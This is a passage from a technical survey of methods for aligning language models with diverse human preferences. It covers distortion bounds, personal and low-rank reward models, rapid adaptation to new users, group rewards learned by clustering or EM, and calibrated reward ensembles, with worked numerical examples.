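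One of their rules shortlists the strongest response on each feature, then picks the one that the most people rank first. Everyone puts a weight of at least $1/d$ on some feature, and the shortlisted response for that feature has at least $1/d$ of it. So everyone gets at least $1/d^2$ from their favourite on the shortlist. The shortlist has at most $d$ responses, so the winner is the favourite of at least $1/d$ of the people, and its average utility is at least $1/d^3$. No average can exceed 1, so the distortion is at most $d^3$.

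Any rule that always picks a single response has a distortion of at least order $d^2$. The best randomised rule that uses the features has a distortion of order $\sqrt d$. For randomised rules that use only rankings, the best bound Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik prove is of order $d$.

These bounds don't get worse as the number of responses grows, but they are weak for language models, which have thousands of internal features. With 4,096 features, $\sqrt d$ is 64. A developer with a particular set of rankings may be able to guarantee much more than these bounds do, and the paper gives an algorithm that finds the choice with the smallest worst-case loss for those rankings.

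### What the worst case leaves out

The method with the best worst-case result can still do worse than another method in a particular population. In the short-story example, NLHF without a KL limit would always pick A, because a majority prefers it to each of the two alternatives. The pooled reward picks B, which has higher average utility than A if the majority likes B nearly as much.

The ratio can also be large when the loss is small. In the example with the special response, the ratio comes closest to 2.53 when the large group gets almost nothing from any response. Both averages and the difference between them are then near zero. The difference is largest, about 0.21, when the ordinary responses are worth roughly 0.35 to that group. The averages are then 0.42 and 0.20, a ratio of 2.0.

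The guarantee improves when people mostly agree. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare the best average that one policy can give everyone, $W^*$, with the average people would get if each received their own favourite, $F$. They prove that a policy that no permitted opponent beats, such as the one NLHF finds, has an average utility of at least

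$$W^* - (D(\eta) - 1)(F - W^*).$$

Suppose $\eta = 5$, people's own favourites give an average satisfaction of 0.9, and the best shared response gives 0.8. The policy then averages at least $0.8 - 1.53 \times 0.1 \approx 0.65$, whereas $D(5)$ alone guarantees only 0.32. If everyone has the same favourite and the KL limit allows it, the policy loses no average satisfaction.

Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion on real ratings from 3,369 people who had tasted four coffees. They simulated one error-free comparison per person, so $D(\eta)$ gave no guarantee. They compared the average satisfaction of each of six overlapping groups with what the best fixed mix of coffees for that group would give under the same KL limit. The groups included the whole sample and others defined by features such as age and coffee expertise. On average, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28 under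 NLHF, far below the worst that theory permits.

But an untrained policy that served the four coffees at random scored 1.12, and a version of NLHF that adjusted its choices to people's groups scored 1.08. Ordinary NLHF raised the average for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. Brodkey and colleagues picked some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average, so an arbitrary group would probably lose less.

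## Learning one reward for each person from shared features

The methods described so far give every user the same policy, so when tastes conflict, some people get answers they don't want. If the data record who made each comparison, a developer can fit a separate reward for each person. But a reward fitted to one person's few judgements is mostly noise, because it has thousands of weights, one for each number that the language model uses to represent a response.

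The usual solution is the linear model again, with shared features and personal weights, but with only a few features, which training learns from the data. A function $\psi$ turns each response into $k$ scores, which might measure things like frankness or length, and person $i$ has $k$ weights, $\theta_i$:

$$r_i(x,y) = \theta_i \cdot \psi(x,y).$$

Everyone's comparisons help to fit $\psi$, and only the $k$ weights have to be learned from each person's own answers. In practice, training finds the $k$ unnamed features that best explain people's choices, and these may not match any quality a person would recognise.

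*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) points out that recommender systems have long used this idea. In a film recommender, the rewards form a table with a row for each person and a column for each film. If tastes differ in $k$ ways, every row is a weighted sum of the same $k$ basic rows, so a few ratings from a person are enough to estimate the rest of their row. A developer can learn each film's column separately, but there are far too many possible texts to give each one a column, so $\psi$ has to compute any text's scores from its content.

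### How many numbers there are to learn

Suppose the language model represents each response by $d = 4{,}096$ numbers, $\psi$ is a linear map from these to $k = 8$ features, and there are $N = 1{,}000$ annotators. Learning a separate reward for each annotator requires $Nd$ weights, or about 4.1 million. Sharing the features requires $dk = 32{,}768$ weights for the map and $Nk = 8{,}000$ for the annotators, or about 41,000 in total.

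If each annotator makes 20 comparisons, separate rewards have about 200 weights per comparison, and the shared design has two. Two weights per comparison is still a lot, so developers need a penalty or limit on the size of the weights. But once the map is fixed, a new person adds only eight unknowns. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) compared the two designs and found that separate models did poorly because they couldn't use what people's preferences had in common. The shared design helped with fewer than ten answers from a person.

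### Fitting the features and the people together

Park and colleagues give an algorithm for the shared design that has three steps:

1. Choose $\psi$ and all the weight vectors together, so that everyone's recorded choices are as probable as possible:
$$\max_{\psi,\,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \sigma\Big(\theta_i\cdot\big(\psi(x_{ij},y_{w,ij}) - \psi(x_{ij},y_{l,ij})\big)\Big),$$
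with a limit on the length of each $\theta_i$.
2. Collect the plausible rewards, meaning those whose reward gaps on the training pairs are close to the fitted ones.
3. For each person, choose the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over a reference policy, where the guarantee has to hold for every plausible reward.

In the first step, people with opposite tastes help each other because their choices train the same features. If one person always picks frank answers and another always rejects them, both help train $\psi$ to represent frankness, and their weights on it have opposite signs. In a pooled reward, their preferences would cancel out.

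The last two steps guard against uncertainty about a person's weights. Suppose the best estimate is that someone puts a weight of 1 on frankness and 0 on length, but the weight on length could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. The first of two responses scores 2 on frankness and 3 on length, and the second scores 1.5 and 0. Under the best estimate, the first response is worth 2 and the second 1.5. In the worst case, the weight on length is −0.5, and the first response is worth only 0.5 while the second is still worth 1.5. The algorithm picks the second response because it compares worst cases.

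When a new person joins later, a second algorithm freezes $\psi$, fits only $\theta_0$ to that person's comparisons, and then applies the same two cautious steps.

### What other people's data can and cannot improve

Park and colleagues bound each person's shortfall, which is the expected reward they lose by getting the learned policy instead of the best one for them. Leaving out logarithms and a small term from the penalty, the bound has the form

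$$(\text{shortfall}_i)^2 \;\le\; C\left(\frac{k\,M}{Nn} + \frac{k}{n}\right),$$

where $M$ measures the complexity of the whole family of rewards. $C$ is larger when the compared responses are unlike those that the best policy would write.

The first term is the error in the shared features. Its denominator is the total number of comparisons, so adding annotators reduces it even if each one answers the same number of questions. The second term is the error in one person's weights. It depends only on $n$, the number of comparisons that person made, so adding annotators doesn't change it.

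For a linear map, $M$ is about $dk + Nk$, because the family of rewards includes everyone's weights as well as the map. The first term then splits into $dk^2/(Nn)$ and $k^2/n$. With the numbers above, these are about $262/n$ and $64/n$, and the personal term is $8/n$. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 annotators cuts $262/n$ to $2.6/n$ but doesn't change $64/n$.

That leftover 64 may come from the proof rather than from the problem itself. Park and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below a constant times $\sqrt{k/n}$, a lower bound that doesn't include the number of annotators. For a linear map, the upper bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, or about 2.8 for eight features, and they leave open which bound is closer to the smallest shortfall a method can guarantee.

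Once the features are good, halving the guaranteed limit on a person's shortfall takes about four times as many answers from that person. More features describe tastes in finer detail, but each added feature requires more answers from everyone.

These formulas show how the error scales, but their constants are too large for a developer to use them to decide how many comparisons to collect. The constants multiply the personal term by about 90 if rewards can range from −1 to 1, and by about 160,000 if they can range from −3 to 3. They are so large because when two responses have very different rewards, a person's choice between them is almost certain in advance, so it gives little information about the exact weights.

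### Why the annotators have to disagree in every direction

The bounds also assume that everyone's true reward has the shared form, with no private tastes outside the $k$ features. They assume that there is enough data to estimate how the features vary together, and that only one set of features fits the rewards, apart from rotations. For people with unusual tastes, the most important assumption is diversity, meaning that people's weights spread across all $k$ dimensions.

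To check this, one squares each person's weight along a direction in the space of weights and adds up the squares. The total must be at least of order $N/k$ in every direction. If 1,000 people have weight vectors of length 1 spread evenly over eight dimensions, the total in every direction is 125. If instead only ten people care about the eighth feature, and they care about nothing else, the total for that feature is 10, and the model in effect has to learn it from ten people's answers.

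The joint fit is unlikely to learn a feature that nobody in the training data cares about. A newcomer who does care about it then won't get a reward that reflects their taste, however many questions they answer, because the second algorithm changes only the weights on existing features. Varied annotators therefore make personal rewards easier to learn, although they make a pooled reward worse. The responses must also vary, as with Community Alignment.

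### Restricting or splitting the weights

LoRe, proposed by Bose and colleagues, keeps the joint fit but requires each person's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. A personal reward is then a weighted average of $k$ basis rewards. For example, if there are two basis rewards, and one scores a response 2 points above its rival while the other scores it 1 point below, every personal reward puts the response between 2 points above and 1 point below. This prevents wild estimates from a handful of answers, but the model can't represent a taste more extreme than the basis allows.

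With only one basis reward, LoRe's restriction on the weights prevents any personalisation. Suppose the basis reward scores a frank answer 1 and a tactful answer 0. A person with weight $w$ prefers the frank answer by $w(1-0) = w$, so someone who wants tact needs a negative weight, which LoRe doesn't allow. The weights must also sum to one, so everyone has $w = 1$ and therefore the same reward.

A second basis reward that scores tact solves the problem. The two people then have weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and someone with no preference has $(½, ½)$. In Eldagla and colleagues' simulation with deliberately opposed tastes, LoRe did no better than chance with one basis reward, but with two it matched what signed weights achieved with one. In general, the restriction on weights requires only one extra basis reward, so it matters only when $k$ is very small. For example, three basis rewards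 pointing 120 degrees apart can represent a taste in any direction of a two-dimensional space.

Reward basis decomposition, Eldagla and colleagues' own method, allows negative weights and splits them into a population part and a personal deviation, $\theta_i = \bar\theta + \delta_i$. If $V$ is the matrix that defines the shared features, the method adds this penalty to the average logistic loss:

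$$\lambda_{\text{pop}}\,\|V\bar\theta\|^2 + \lambda_{\delta}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|V\delta_i\|^2.$$

The second part pulls each person's reward towards the population's. Relative to the person's own data, the pull is stronger for people who have answered fewer comparisons, and is twice as strong for someone with half the average number as for someone with the average number. Setting every $\delta_i$ to zero leaves a single reward for the whole population, so a developer can measure what personalisation adds by comparing predictions with and without the personal part.

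However, the individual features cannot be interpreted when the weights are signed. Doubling one feature and halving everyone's weight on it would leave all the rewards unchanged, and so would mixing several features together and adjusting the weights to compensate. Only the population's reward and each person's complete reward have a definite meaning.

LoRe and reward basis decomposition also differ in how much influence each person has over the shared features. LoRe averages the loss within each person before summing across people, so everyone counts equally. Reward basis decomposition pools all the comparisons, so someone who answered 300 questions counts ten times as much as someone who answered 30. Pooling favours the tastes of the most active annotators when there are only a few features to share, though neither choice is obviously wrong.

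### Personal changes inside the network

The designs above add a small layer on top of a frozen language model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, change the network's own weights for each person. They build on low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply, which leaves a weight matrix as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices. In their version everyone shares one of the thin matrices, $B$, and each person has their own $W_i$:

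$$\Theta_i = \Theta^{\text{init}}_i + B\,W_i.$$

$B$ contains $k$ directions in which the network can change, and $W_i$ determines how person $i$'s reward model uses them. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and $k = 8$, $W_i$ contains 32,768 numbers, which is 4,096 times the eight weights per person in Park and colleagues' design. The personal term in the error bound grows by the same factor, from $k/n$ to $4{,}096\,k/n$. With two private thin matrices, each person would have 65,536 numbers, so sharing $B$ reduces the total by only about half.

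In return, the theory doesn't need to assume that everyone's reward uses the same $k$ directions. If some people's rewards don't, the bound gains extra terms for what the shared directions miss. One of these terms is specific to each person and measures how far their true reward model is from the closest one that the shared directions can produce. More data doesn't remove this error, and it is largest for people whose tastes few others share. Park and colleagues' method would also have this error in practice, but their theory leaves it out by assuming that the shared directions fit everyone.

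Shared adapters have many parameters for each person, so they suit datasets in which each annotator labelled many pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested theirs on the Reddit summaries from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Bose and colleagues count 40 annotators in that dataset with at least 50 labels each, who labelled about 4,000 pairs each on average.

### Placing a new person from a few answers

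A newcomer supplies a few pairs of responses and says which they prefer in each. There are several ways to get from these answers to a personal reward:

| Method | Output | Computing per newcomer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient fitting | $k$ weights | A short optimisation, about 0.1 seconds | Fits accidents of the few answers |
| Variational preference learning (VPL) | A code that the reward model takes as input | One pass through a small network, 0.2 ms | The code hardly depends on the answers |
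| Variational reward factorisation (VRF) | $k$ non-negative weights | One pass through a small network, 0.6 ms | Places unusual people among familiar tastes |
| Meta reward modelling (MRM) | $k$ weights | Usually one gradient step | Stays close to the average person |
| In-context adaptation | A prediction for each new pair | No fitting, but the model reads the answers again for each prediction | Misjudges people unlike those in training |

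The times come from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) and exclude the time the language model takes to read the newcomer's pairs. Lee and colleagues calculate that a million newcomers would take VRF under 10 minutes and the slowest gradient method over 30 hours. But each person needs this only once, and the work is easy to divide between machines, so an extra tenth of a second per person is unlikely to decide which method a developer uses.

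**Gradient fitting** is Park and colleagues' second algorithm without the cautious steps. LoRe and reward basis decomposition use it too. With frozen features, the loss has no false minima, so the optimisation reliably finds the best fit. But the best fit to a few choices can be misleading. Suppose a newcomer chooses an answer that scores 1 point higher on frankness and 2 points higher on length than the alternative. The best-fitting weights are proportional to these differences, so length gets twice as much weight as frankness, even if the person chose the answer because it was frank.

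A second question can correct this. If the newcomer also chooses an answer that is 1 point franker and 2 points shorter, the evidence about length cancels out and all the weight goes to frankness. Randomly chosen questions may take a long time to separate frankness from length. Eldagla and colleagues found that weights fitted to five pairs per newcomer predicted slightly worse than the population's reward did.

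**Variational encoders.** An encoder is a network that learns, from many people's data, to turn a set of answers directly into a description of the person, called a code. Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL) in 2024. Its encoder outputs a bell curve over possible codes, and training draws a code at random from that curve. The reward model takes the code and the response as input. A penalty keeps each person's curve close to a standard one, so that codes between those of known people also produce sensible rewards.

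The penalty can also make VPL stop personalising, because it is lowest when everyone has the same curve. The reward model can already predict many choices from the text alone, so training can settle on an encoder that gives nearly the same output for everyone. Researchers call this posterior collapse. The reward model then does not use the code and works like a pooled reward.

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests for this by swapping the winner and loser in every pair one person has judged, which creates an imaginary person with exactly opposite tastes. In a working encoder, the mean of the curve flips to its mirror image and the spread stays the same, while in a collapsed one neither changes much. The paper then uses the mirror pattern to guide training. Bose and colleagues saw a similar symptom in VPL, whose codes hardly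 moved when they gave it more answers from each newcomer.

Lee and colleagues' method, VRF, combines an encoder with a weighted sum of basis rewards. The encoder turns each answer into its own bell curve, and a formula combines the curves, giving more weight to the narrower ones. In one dimension, suppose one answer's curve is centred at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another's is centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 1. The first gets four times as much weight, so the combined curve is centred at $(4 \times 1 - 1)/5 = 0.6$, with a standard deviation of 0.45.

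Each basis reward also has a bell curve in the same space, and a person gets more weight on the bases whose curves are closer to their own. Suppose a person's curve is centred at 0.6 and two bases are centred at 1 and −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.45. The squared distances are then 0.16 and 2.56, which give weights of 92% and 8% at a temperature of 1.

VRF also makes less confident predictions for people with mixed weights. Suppose someone has equal weights on two bases, and the reward gaps between two responses are 3 on one basis and −1 on the other. The average gap of 1 would normally give a 73% chance of choosing the first response, but VRF lowers this to 65% because the gaps differ between bases.

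A weakness of the formula for combining answers is that the combined spread depends only on the separate spreads, so two answers that contradict each other produce as much certainty as two that agree. In Lee and colleagues' case studies, a person with varied tastes got a wider spread than one with narrower tastes and the same number of answers, but this can only have happened because the encoder gave some single answers a wide spread. Training also pushes everyone's description towards the regions around the shared bases. This helps people with few answers if their tastes are common, but it makes a familiar, wrong description more likely for someone with a rare taste.

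**A better starting point.** Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, still use gradient fitting, but they train the point from which it starts. Their method, MRM, rehearses the arrival of newcomers. In an inner loop, it starts from shared weights $\theta_0$ and adapts them to a small part of one person's data:

$$\theta_i = \theta_0 - \alpha\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_0).$$

The outer loop tests the adapted weights on the rest of that person's data, then adjusts both $\theta_0$ and the basis rewards so that the same small step would have worked better. Cai and colleagues use 10% of each person's training data for the step and 90% for the test. The outer loop adds more computation to training, but adapting to a new person takes only one gradient step. Two basis rewards were enough in their experiments.

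It isn't clear how much MRM personalises the reward. Cai and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, whose first step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, which they set to 0.001 for PRISM. If the optimiser restarts for each person, one step barely changes the two weights. That small change could still matter if the basis rewards are large, but some of MRM's benefit may come from a better shared reward.

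MRM also gives extra weight in training to people whose choices it predicts badly. With Cai and colleagues' settings, a person whose loss is 0.5 above the median of their training batch counts 2.7 times as much as one whose loss is 0.5 below it. This keeps training from neglecting people with unusual tastes. But people who click carelessly also have a high loss, and the method can't tell the two groups apart. Concentrating only on the tenth of people with the highest loss lowered overall accuracy and didn't help the worst-served people either.

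**In-context adaptation.** Large language models can often pick up a task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, apply this to preferences. Their model reads a person's $M$ answered pairs and one new pair, then predicts the choice on the new one. In the simple version that they analyse, the prediction is

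$$\sigma\!\left(\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j\,\Delta_j\Big)^{\!\top} U\,\Delta_{\text{new}}\right),$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the difference in features between the two responses in pair $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 or −1 depending on which one the person chose. The model averages the differences in the direction of the person's choices, then applies a matrix $U$ that it learned from other people.

Sun and colleagues prove that this can give wrong predictions for some people even with unlimited answers. The cause is again the bend in the logistic curve. Suppose there is one feature and every pair differs by one unit. A person with a true weight of 1 produces an average of 0.46, and a person with a weight of 4 produces 0.96. If training has set $U$ to turn 0.46 into 1, it turns 0.96 into about 2.1. The model then predicts that the second person will choose their preferred response 89% of the time,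 when the true figure is 98%. With several features, the ratio between weights can also be wrong. If pairs differ by one unit on both of two features, in random directions, true weights of 4 and 2 produce averages in a ratio of about 7.5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

The proposed remedy is to use response times. Under the drift-diffusion model, the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the strength of preference, so a fixed matrix can decode it. Computing these averages requires several people with the same tastes to answer each question. In simulations, using response times greatly improved predictions for people unlike those in training, both in the simple model and in GPT-2, a small standard language model.

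Sun and colleagues prove that adaptation from choices alone is impossible for a model with one simplified layer, which can only multiply the average by a fixed matrix. They call such adaptation fundamentally impossible, but the proof doesn't cover other models. A model that could undo the curve would recover the weight of 4 from the average of 0.96, as gradient fitting does given enough answers. GPT-2's poor results without response times suggest that larger networks don't necessarily learn this correction, although they could.

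### From a personal reward to personal answers

The simplest way to use a personal reward is to leave the language model unchanged, sample several responses to each prompt, and give the user the one with the highest personal reward. Lee and colleagues steer answers this way. Each prompt takes several times as much computing, and the user can only get a response that the model was already likely to write. If one response in 100 has the style a person wants, 16 samples have only a 15% chance of including at least one, and it takes about 300 samples to raise that chance to 95%.

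Fine-tuning can make rare styles common, but training a model for every user is expensive. Bose and colleagues propose training only $k$ models, one for each basis reward, and mixing them according to a person's weights. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why this can work. If $\pi_j$ is the best policy for basis reward $\psi_j$, and a person's weights sum to one, then

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j(y\mid x)^{\theta_{ij}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\theta_{ij}\,\psi_j(x,y)\Big),$$

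which is the best policy for that person's own reward. If the weights don't sum to one, the reference model can make up the difference with a weight of its own. The identity is exact for whole responses, but language models write one token at a time, and mixing their predictions for each token only approximates it. Running $k$ models for every answer also costs about $k$ times as much, which favours methods that need only two or three basis rewards.

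Park and colleagues' algorithm produces a separate policy for each person, and they acknowledge that fine-tuning a language model for every individual may be impractical. As an alternative, they sort people into clusters and fine-tune one model per cluster.

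## Learning one reward for each group

Suppose 1,000 annotators have made 20 comparisons each. To learn a personal reward, a developer has to estimate one person's weights from 20 answers. If the developer sorts the annotators into five equal groups, each group's reward can be learned from 4,000 comparisons, and there are five models to fine-tune and run instead of 1,000. But everyone in a group gets the same reward, so grouping works well only if the members want nearly the same things.

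Nobody knows the right groups in advance, so the developer has to find the groups and their rewards together.

### Sorting people by their choices

Park and colleagues start from shared features that they have already learned, and look for $K$ weight vectors, $\theta_{(1)},\dots,\theta_{(K)}$. Each person counts towards whichever one explains their choices best:

$$\max_{\theta_{(1)},\dots,\theta_{(K)}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{g\in\{1,\dots,K\}}\;\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(\theta_{(g)}\cdot\Delta_{ij}\big),$$

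where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the difference in features between the response that person $i$ chose in comparison $j$ and the one they rejected. The natural way to solve this is to alternate between two steps:

1. Put each person in the group whose reward makes their recorded choices most probable.
2. Refit each group's reward to its members' comparisons.

Neither step can make the overall fit worse, so the process converges, though possibly on a poor grouping. Park and colleagues' practical version trains language models directly with DPO. It starts by training each group's model on the comparisons of one randomly chosen person. In every round, it reassigns a few randomly chosen people and takes some training steps on their data. It reassigns everyone at the end.

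A test on the five most active annotators of the Reddit summaries used two groups. With an 8-billion-parameter model whose upper layers were also retrained, group rewards predicted held-out choices significantly better than a pooled reward. But each annotator supplied 5,373 training comparisons, so the result may not hold for people who supply only 20.

People who have answered only a few questions can easily end up in the wrong group. Suppose members of one group pick the franker answer 70% of the time and members of the other pick it 30% of the time. After five questions, 16% of people will have given mostly answers typical of the other group. After 20 questions, about 3% will land in the wrong group. A group reward can be worse for these people than a pooled one, because it favours the answers they tend to reject.

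### More groups or more data per group

Suppose people's weights on frankness are spread evenly from −1 to 1. With one group, people's weights differ from the group's by 0.5 on average. This difference falls to about 0.25 with two groups and about 0.125 with four. But each doubling of the number of groups, $K$, halves the data available to learn each reward.

Park and colleagues' bound on the average person's shortfall contains both effects. Without logarithms and one smaller term, it has the form

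$$(\text{average shortfall})^4 \;\le\; C\left(\frac{kK}{n}+\frac{kM}{Nn}+\text{mismatch}^2\right).$$

The first term is variance, the error from fitting rewards to limited data, and it grows with $K$. The second is the error in the shared features, where $M$ again measures the complexity of the whole family of rewards. The third is bias, the error from giving different people the same reward. A person's mismatch with their group is the largest difference, over all rewards in the family, between how well a reward predicts that person's choices and how well it predicts the group's. The average mismatch over people usually falls as $K$ rises, and it reaches zero when everyone has their own group.

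The fourth power makes this guarantee improve slowly. If the mismatch is negligible, halving the guaranteed shortfall takes 16 times as many answers from each person, compared with four times for personal rewards. In both cases, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to the square root of the error in predicting choices. That error shrinks like $1/n$ for personal rewards, but Park and colleagues can prove only that it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for groups. Their proof has to cover every possible way of sorting people, because the algorithm picks the grouping after seeing the data. It also has to allow for the role of chance in which group fits each person best.

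The bound therefore doesn't show that group rewards beat personal rewards when data are scarce, which is the main reason to use groups. For numbers below one, a fourth root is larger than a square root, so groups have the weaker guarantee even with few answers per person. The bound for groups is probably too pessimistic, because its first term divides by only $n$, although the algorithm fits the $kK$ weights of the $K$ rewards to all $Nn$ comparisons.

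The grouping algorithm also omits the cautious steps that Park and colleagues use for personal rewards, because those steps would have to account for every possible grouping. The theorem instead assumes that the comparisons cover the kinds of responses any policy might produce.

### Letting people belong partly to several groups

A person whose answers fit two groups almost equally well still has to go into one of them under this scheme. Expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method, instead gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. Chidambaram and colleagues combine it with DPO, so each group $g$ has its own language model, $\pi_g$. The model's implied probability of a choice is the one that DPO uses:

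$$P_g(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_g(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_g(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

If $q_g$ is the estimated share of people in group $g$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that person $i$ belongs to it:

$$\gamma_{ig}=\frac{q_g\prod_{j}P_g(\text{choice}_{ij})}{\sum_{h}q_h\prod_{j}P_h(\text{choice}_{ij})}.$$

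Take two groups with equal shares and an annotator who has compared five pairs of frank and tactful answers. The current models give her choices these probabilities:

| Pair | Her choice | Probability under group 1 | Probability under group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Frank | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Tactful | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | Frank | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Tactful | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| All five | | 0.0605 | 0.0252 |

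The last row multiplies the five probabilities. Her choices are 2.4 times as probable under group 1, so her membership probabilities move from 50% each to

$$\gamma_1=\frac{0.5\times0.0605}{0.5\times0.0605+0.5\times0.0252}\approx0.71 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \gamma_2\approx0.29.$$

The second half of the round updates the groups. Each group's new share is the average of all annotators' probabilities of belonging to it. If there are three other annotators, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 for group 1, its share rises from 50% to 69%. Both models then train on all the comparisons with a weighted DPO loss. Each of this annotator's five choices has a weight of 0.71 for group 1 and 0.29 for group 2, whereas hard sorting would have assigned all five to group 1 alone.

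In the next round, group 1's larger share would raise her probability of belonging to it to 84%, even if the models' predictions stayed the same. More answers would also raise this probability. Twenty answers in the same pattern would have made her choices 33 times as probable under group 1, giving her a 97% probability of belonging to it in the first round.

The result depends on the starting point. If all the models start as identical copies, every membership probability is $1/K$, every model gets the same update, and the groups never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues start from the output of k-means, a simpler clustering method, and acknowledge that EM can still get stuck. It also can't recover the groups from data that contain too little information about each person, such as the single two-way choices discussed earlier.

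### Describing people as mixtures of prototypes

With EM, the probabilities represent uncertainty about which group a person belongs to. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that a person can be between groups. Training learns $K$ prototypes, and each person has $K$ non-negative weights that sum to one.

In one version, each prototype is an ideal response, represented as a point in a learned space. A person's own ideal is a weighted average of the prototypes, and they like responses close to it. Suppose the only feature is length, and the two prototypes are 100 and 500 words. A person with weights of 75% and 25% has an ideal of 200 words, so they prefer a 250-word answer to a 100-word one. A linear reward can't represent a preference for a middle length, because it always favours either the longest answer or the shortest.

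In the other version, each prototype is a function that turns a prompt into a direction in the learned space, and a response scores highly if it points the same way. A personal reward is then a weighted average of $K$ basis rewards, as in LoRe. PAL is a compromise between group and personal rewards, because it has to learn only $K$ weights for a new person but can still give them their own reward.

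For a linear version of the ideal-point model, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed from each person grows with $K$, if there are enough people to learn the shared part. Their bound requires about $D^2/K$ people, where $D$ is the length of the list of numbers that represents a response. With $D = 1{,}000$ and two prototypes, that is 500,000 people.

PAL needed far fewer comparisons in practice, but the problem was easy. In the main experiment on text, a majority of the annotators always preferred longer summaries and the rest always preferred shorter ones. With two prototypes, a PAL model built on a 350-million-parameter language model predicted 92.8% of choices by people in the training data, and 91.6% of choices by new people after ten comparisons each. An earlier clustering method predicted 91.1% and 54.6% respectively, but it treated all new people alike.

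Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of real choices between generated images. PAL beat earlier models even with a single prototype, so personalisation can't explain all of the gain. They suspect that strict labelling instructions make datasets like this one too uniform to test personalisation properly.

### Matching the split without sorting anyone

All these methods need a record of who made each comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses only the share of annotators who preferred each response. It fits a small set of weighted rewards, called an ensemble. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, the rewards that score A higher than B should have 70% of the total weight.

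Let reward $r_g$ have weight $\alpha_g$, with the weights summing to one. The ensemble's vote for $y$ over $z$ is

$$\hat p(y\succ z)=\sum_{g=1}^{K}\alpha_g\,\mathbf 1\{r_g(y)>r_g(z)\},$$

and the ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(\hat p(y\succ z)-P(y\succ z)\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where the average runs over prompts and pairs of responses from the starting model. In the short-story example, a reward that ranks A, B, C with a weight of 0.6 and one that ranks B, C, A with a weight of 0.4 reproduce all three splits exactly, which no single reward can do.

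The main guarantee is that an ensemble of order $1/\varepsilon$ rewards is always enough to achieve an expected squared error of $\varepsilon$, however many annotators, prompts and responses there are. To see why, consider an ensemble made of the rewards of $K$ randomly chosen annotators, weighted equally. If a share $p$ of the population prefers $y$ to $z$, the share in the sample is $p$ on average, with variance $p(1-p)/K$. The expected squared error is therefore at most $1/(4K)$, so at least one sample does that well. For a typical error of 10 percentage points, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 25 rewards are enough.

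The theorem shows that such an ensemble exists, but a developer can't observe annotators' rewards and pick from them. Halpern and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm always finds a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt with known shares. Their practical method adds one reward at a time. They train the first on the observed shares and each later one on the error that remains, then recompute all the weights. Suppose annotators split 70–30 in favour of response A over B, and the first reward scores A higher. The ensemble's predicted share for A is then 100%, which is 30 points too high, so training pushes the second reward towards scoring B higher. If it does, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would fit that pair exactly.

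On four datasets, ensembles of two to four rewards had a lower calibration error on unseen prompts than a single reward that predicts the majority's choice on every pair. This benchmark is easy to beat when people are closely divided. Two opposite rewards with equal weights predict a 50–50 split on every pair, and this useless ensemble beats the benchmark whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average majority is 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so beating the benchmark there is weak evidence. The result is more convincing for the Reddit summaries, where the average is 84%.

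A calibrated ensemble also needn't match any real groups. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, so every pair splits 50–50. An ensemble with the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B has the same splits, but one of its two rewards ranks B first, and nobody in the population does. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit, since the two cases can't be distinguished from pairwise shares. A developer can still use the ensemble to offer several different answers, or to vary answers from one request to the next, but it is less suitable for working out what a particular kind of person wants.

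### Choosing the number of groups

Developers usually try several values of $K$ and keep the one that best predicts choices they held back from training. Chen and colleagues choose the number of prototypes this way. Halpern and colleagues suggest adding rewards until the error on held-out data stops falling. In their experiments, the gains tapered off at around six rewards.

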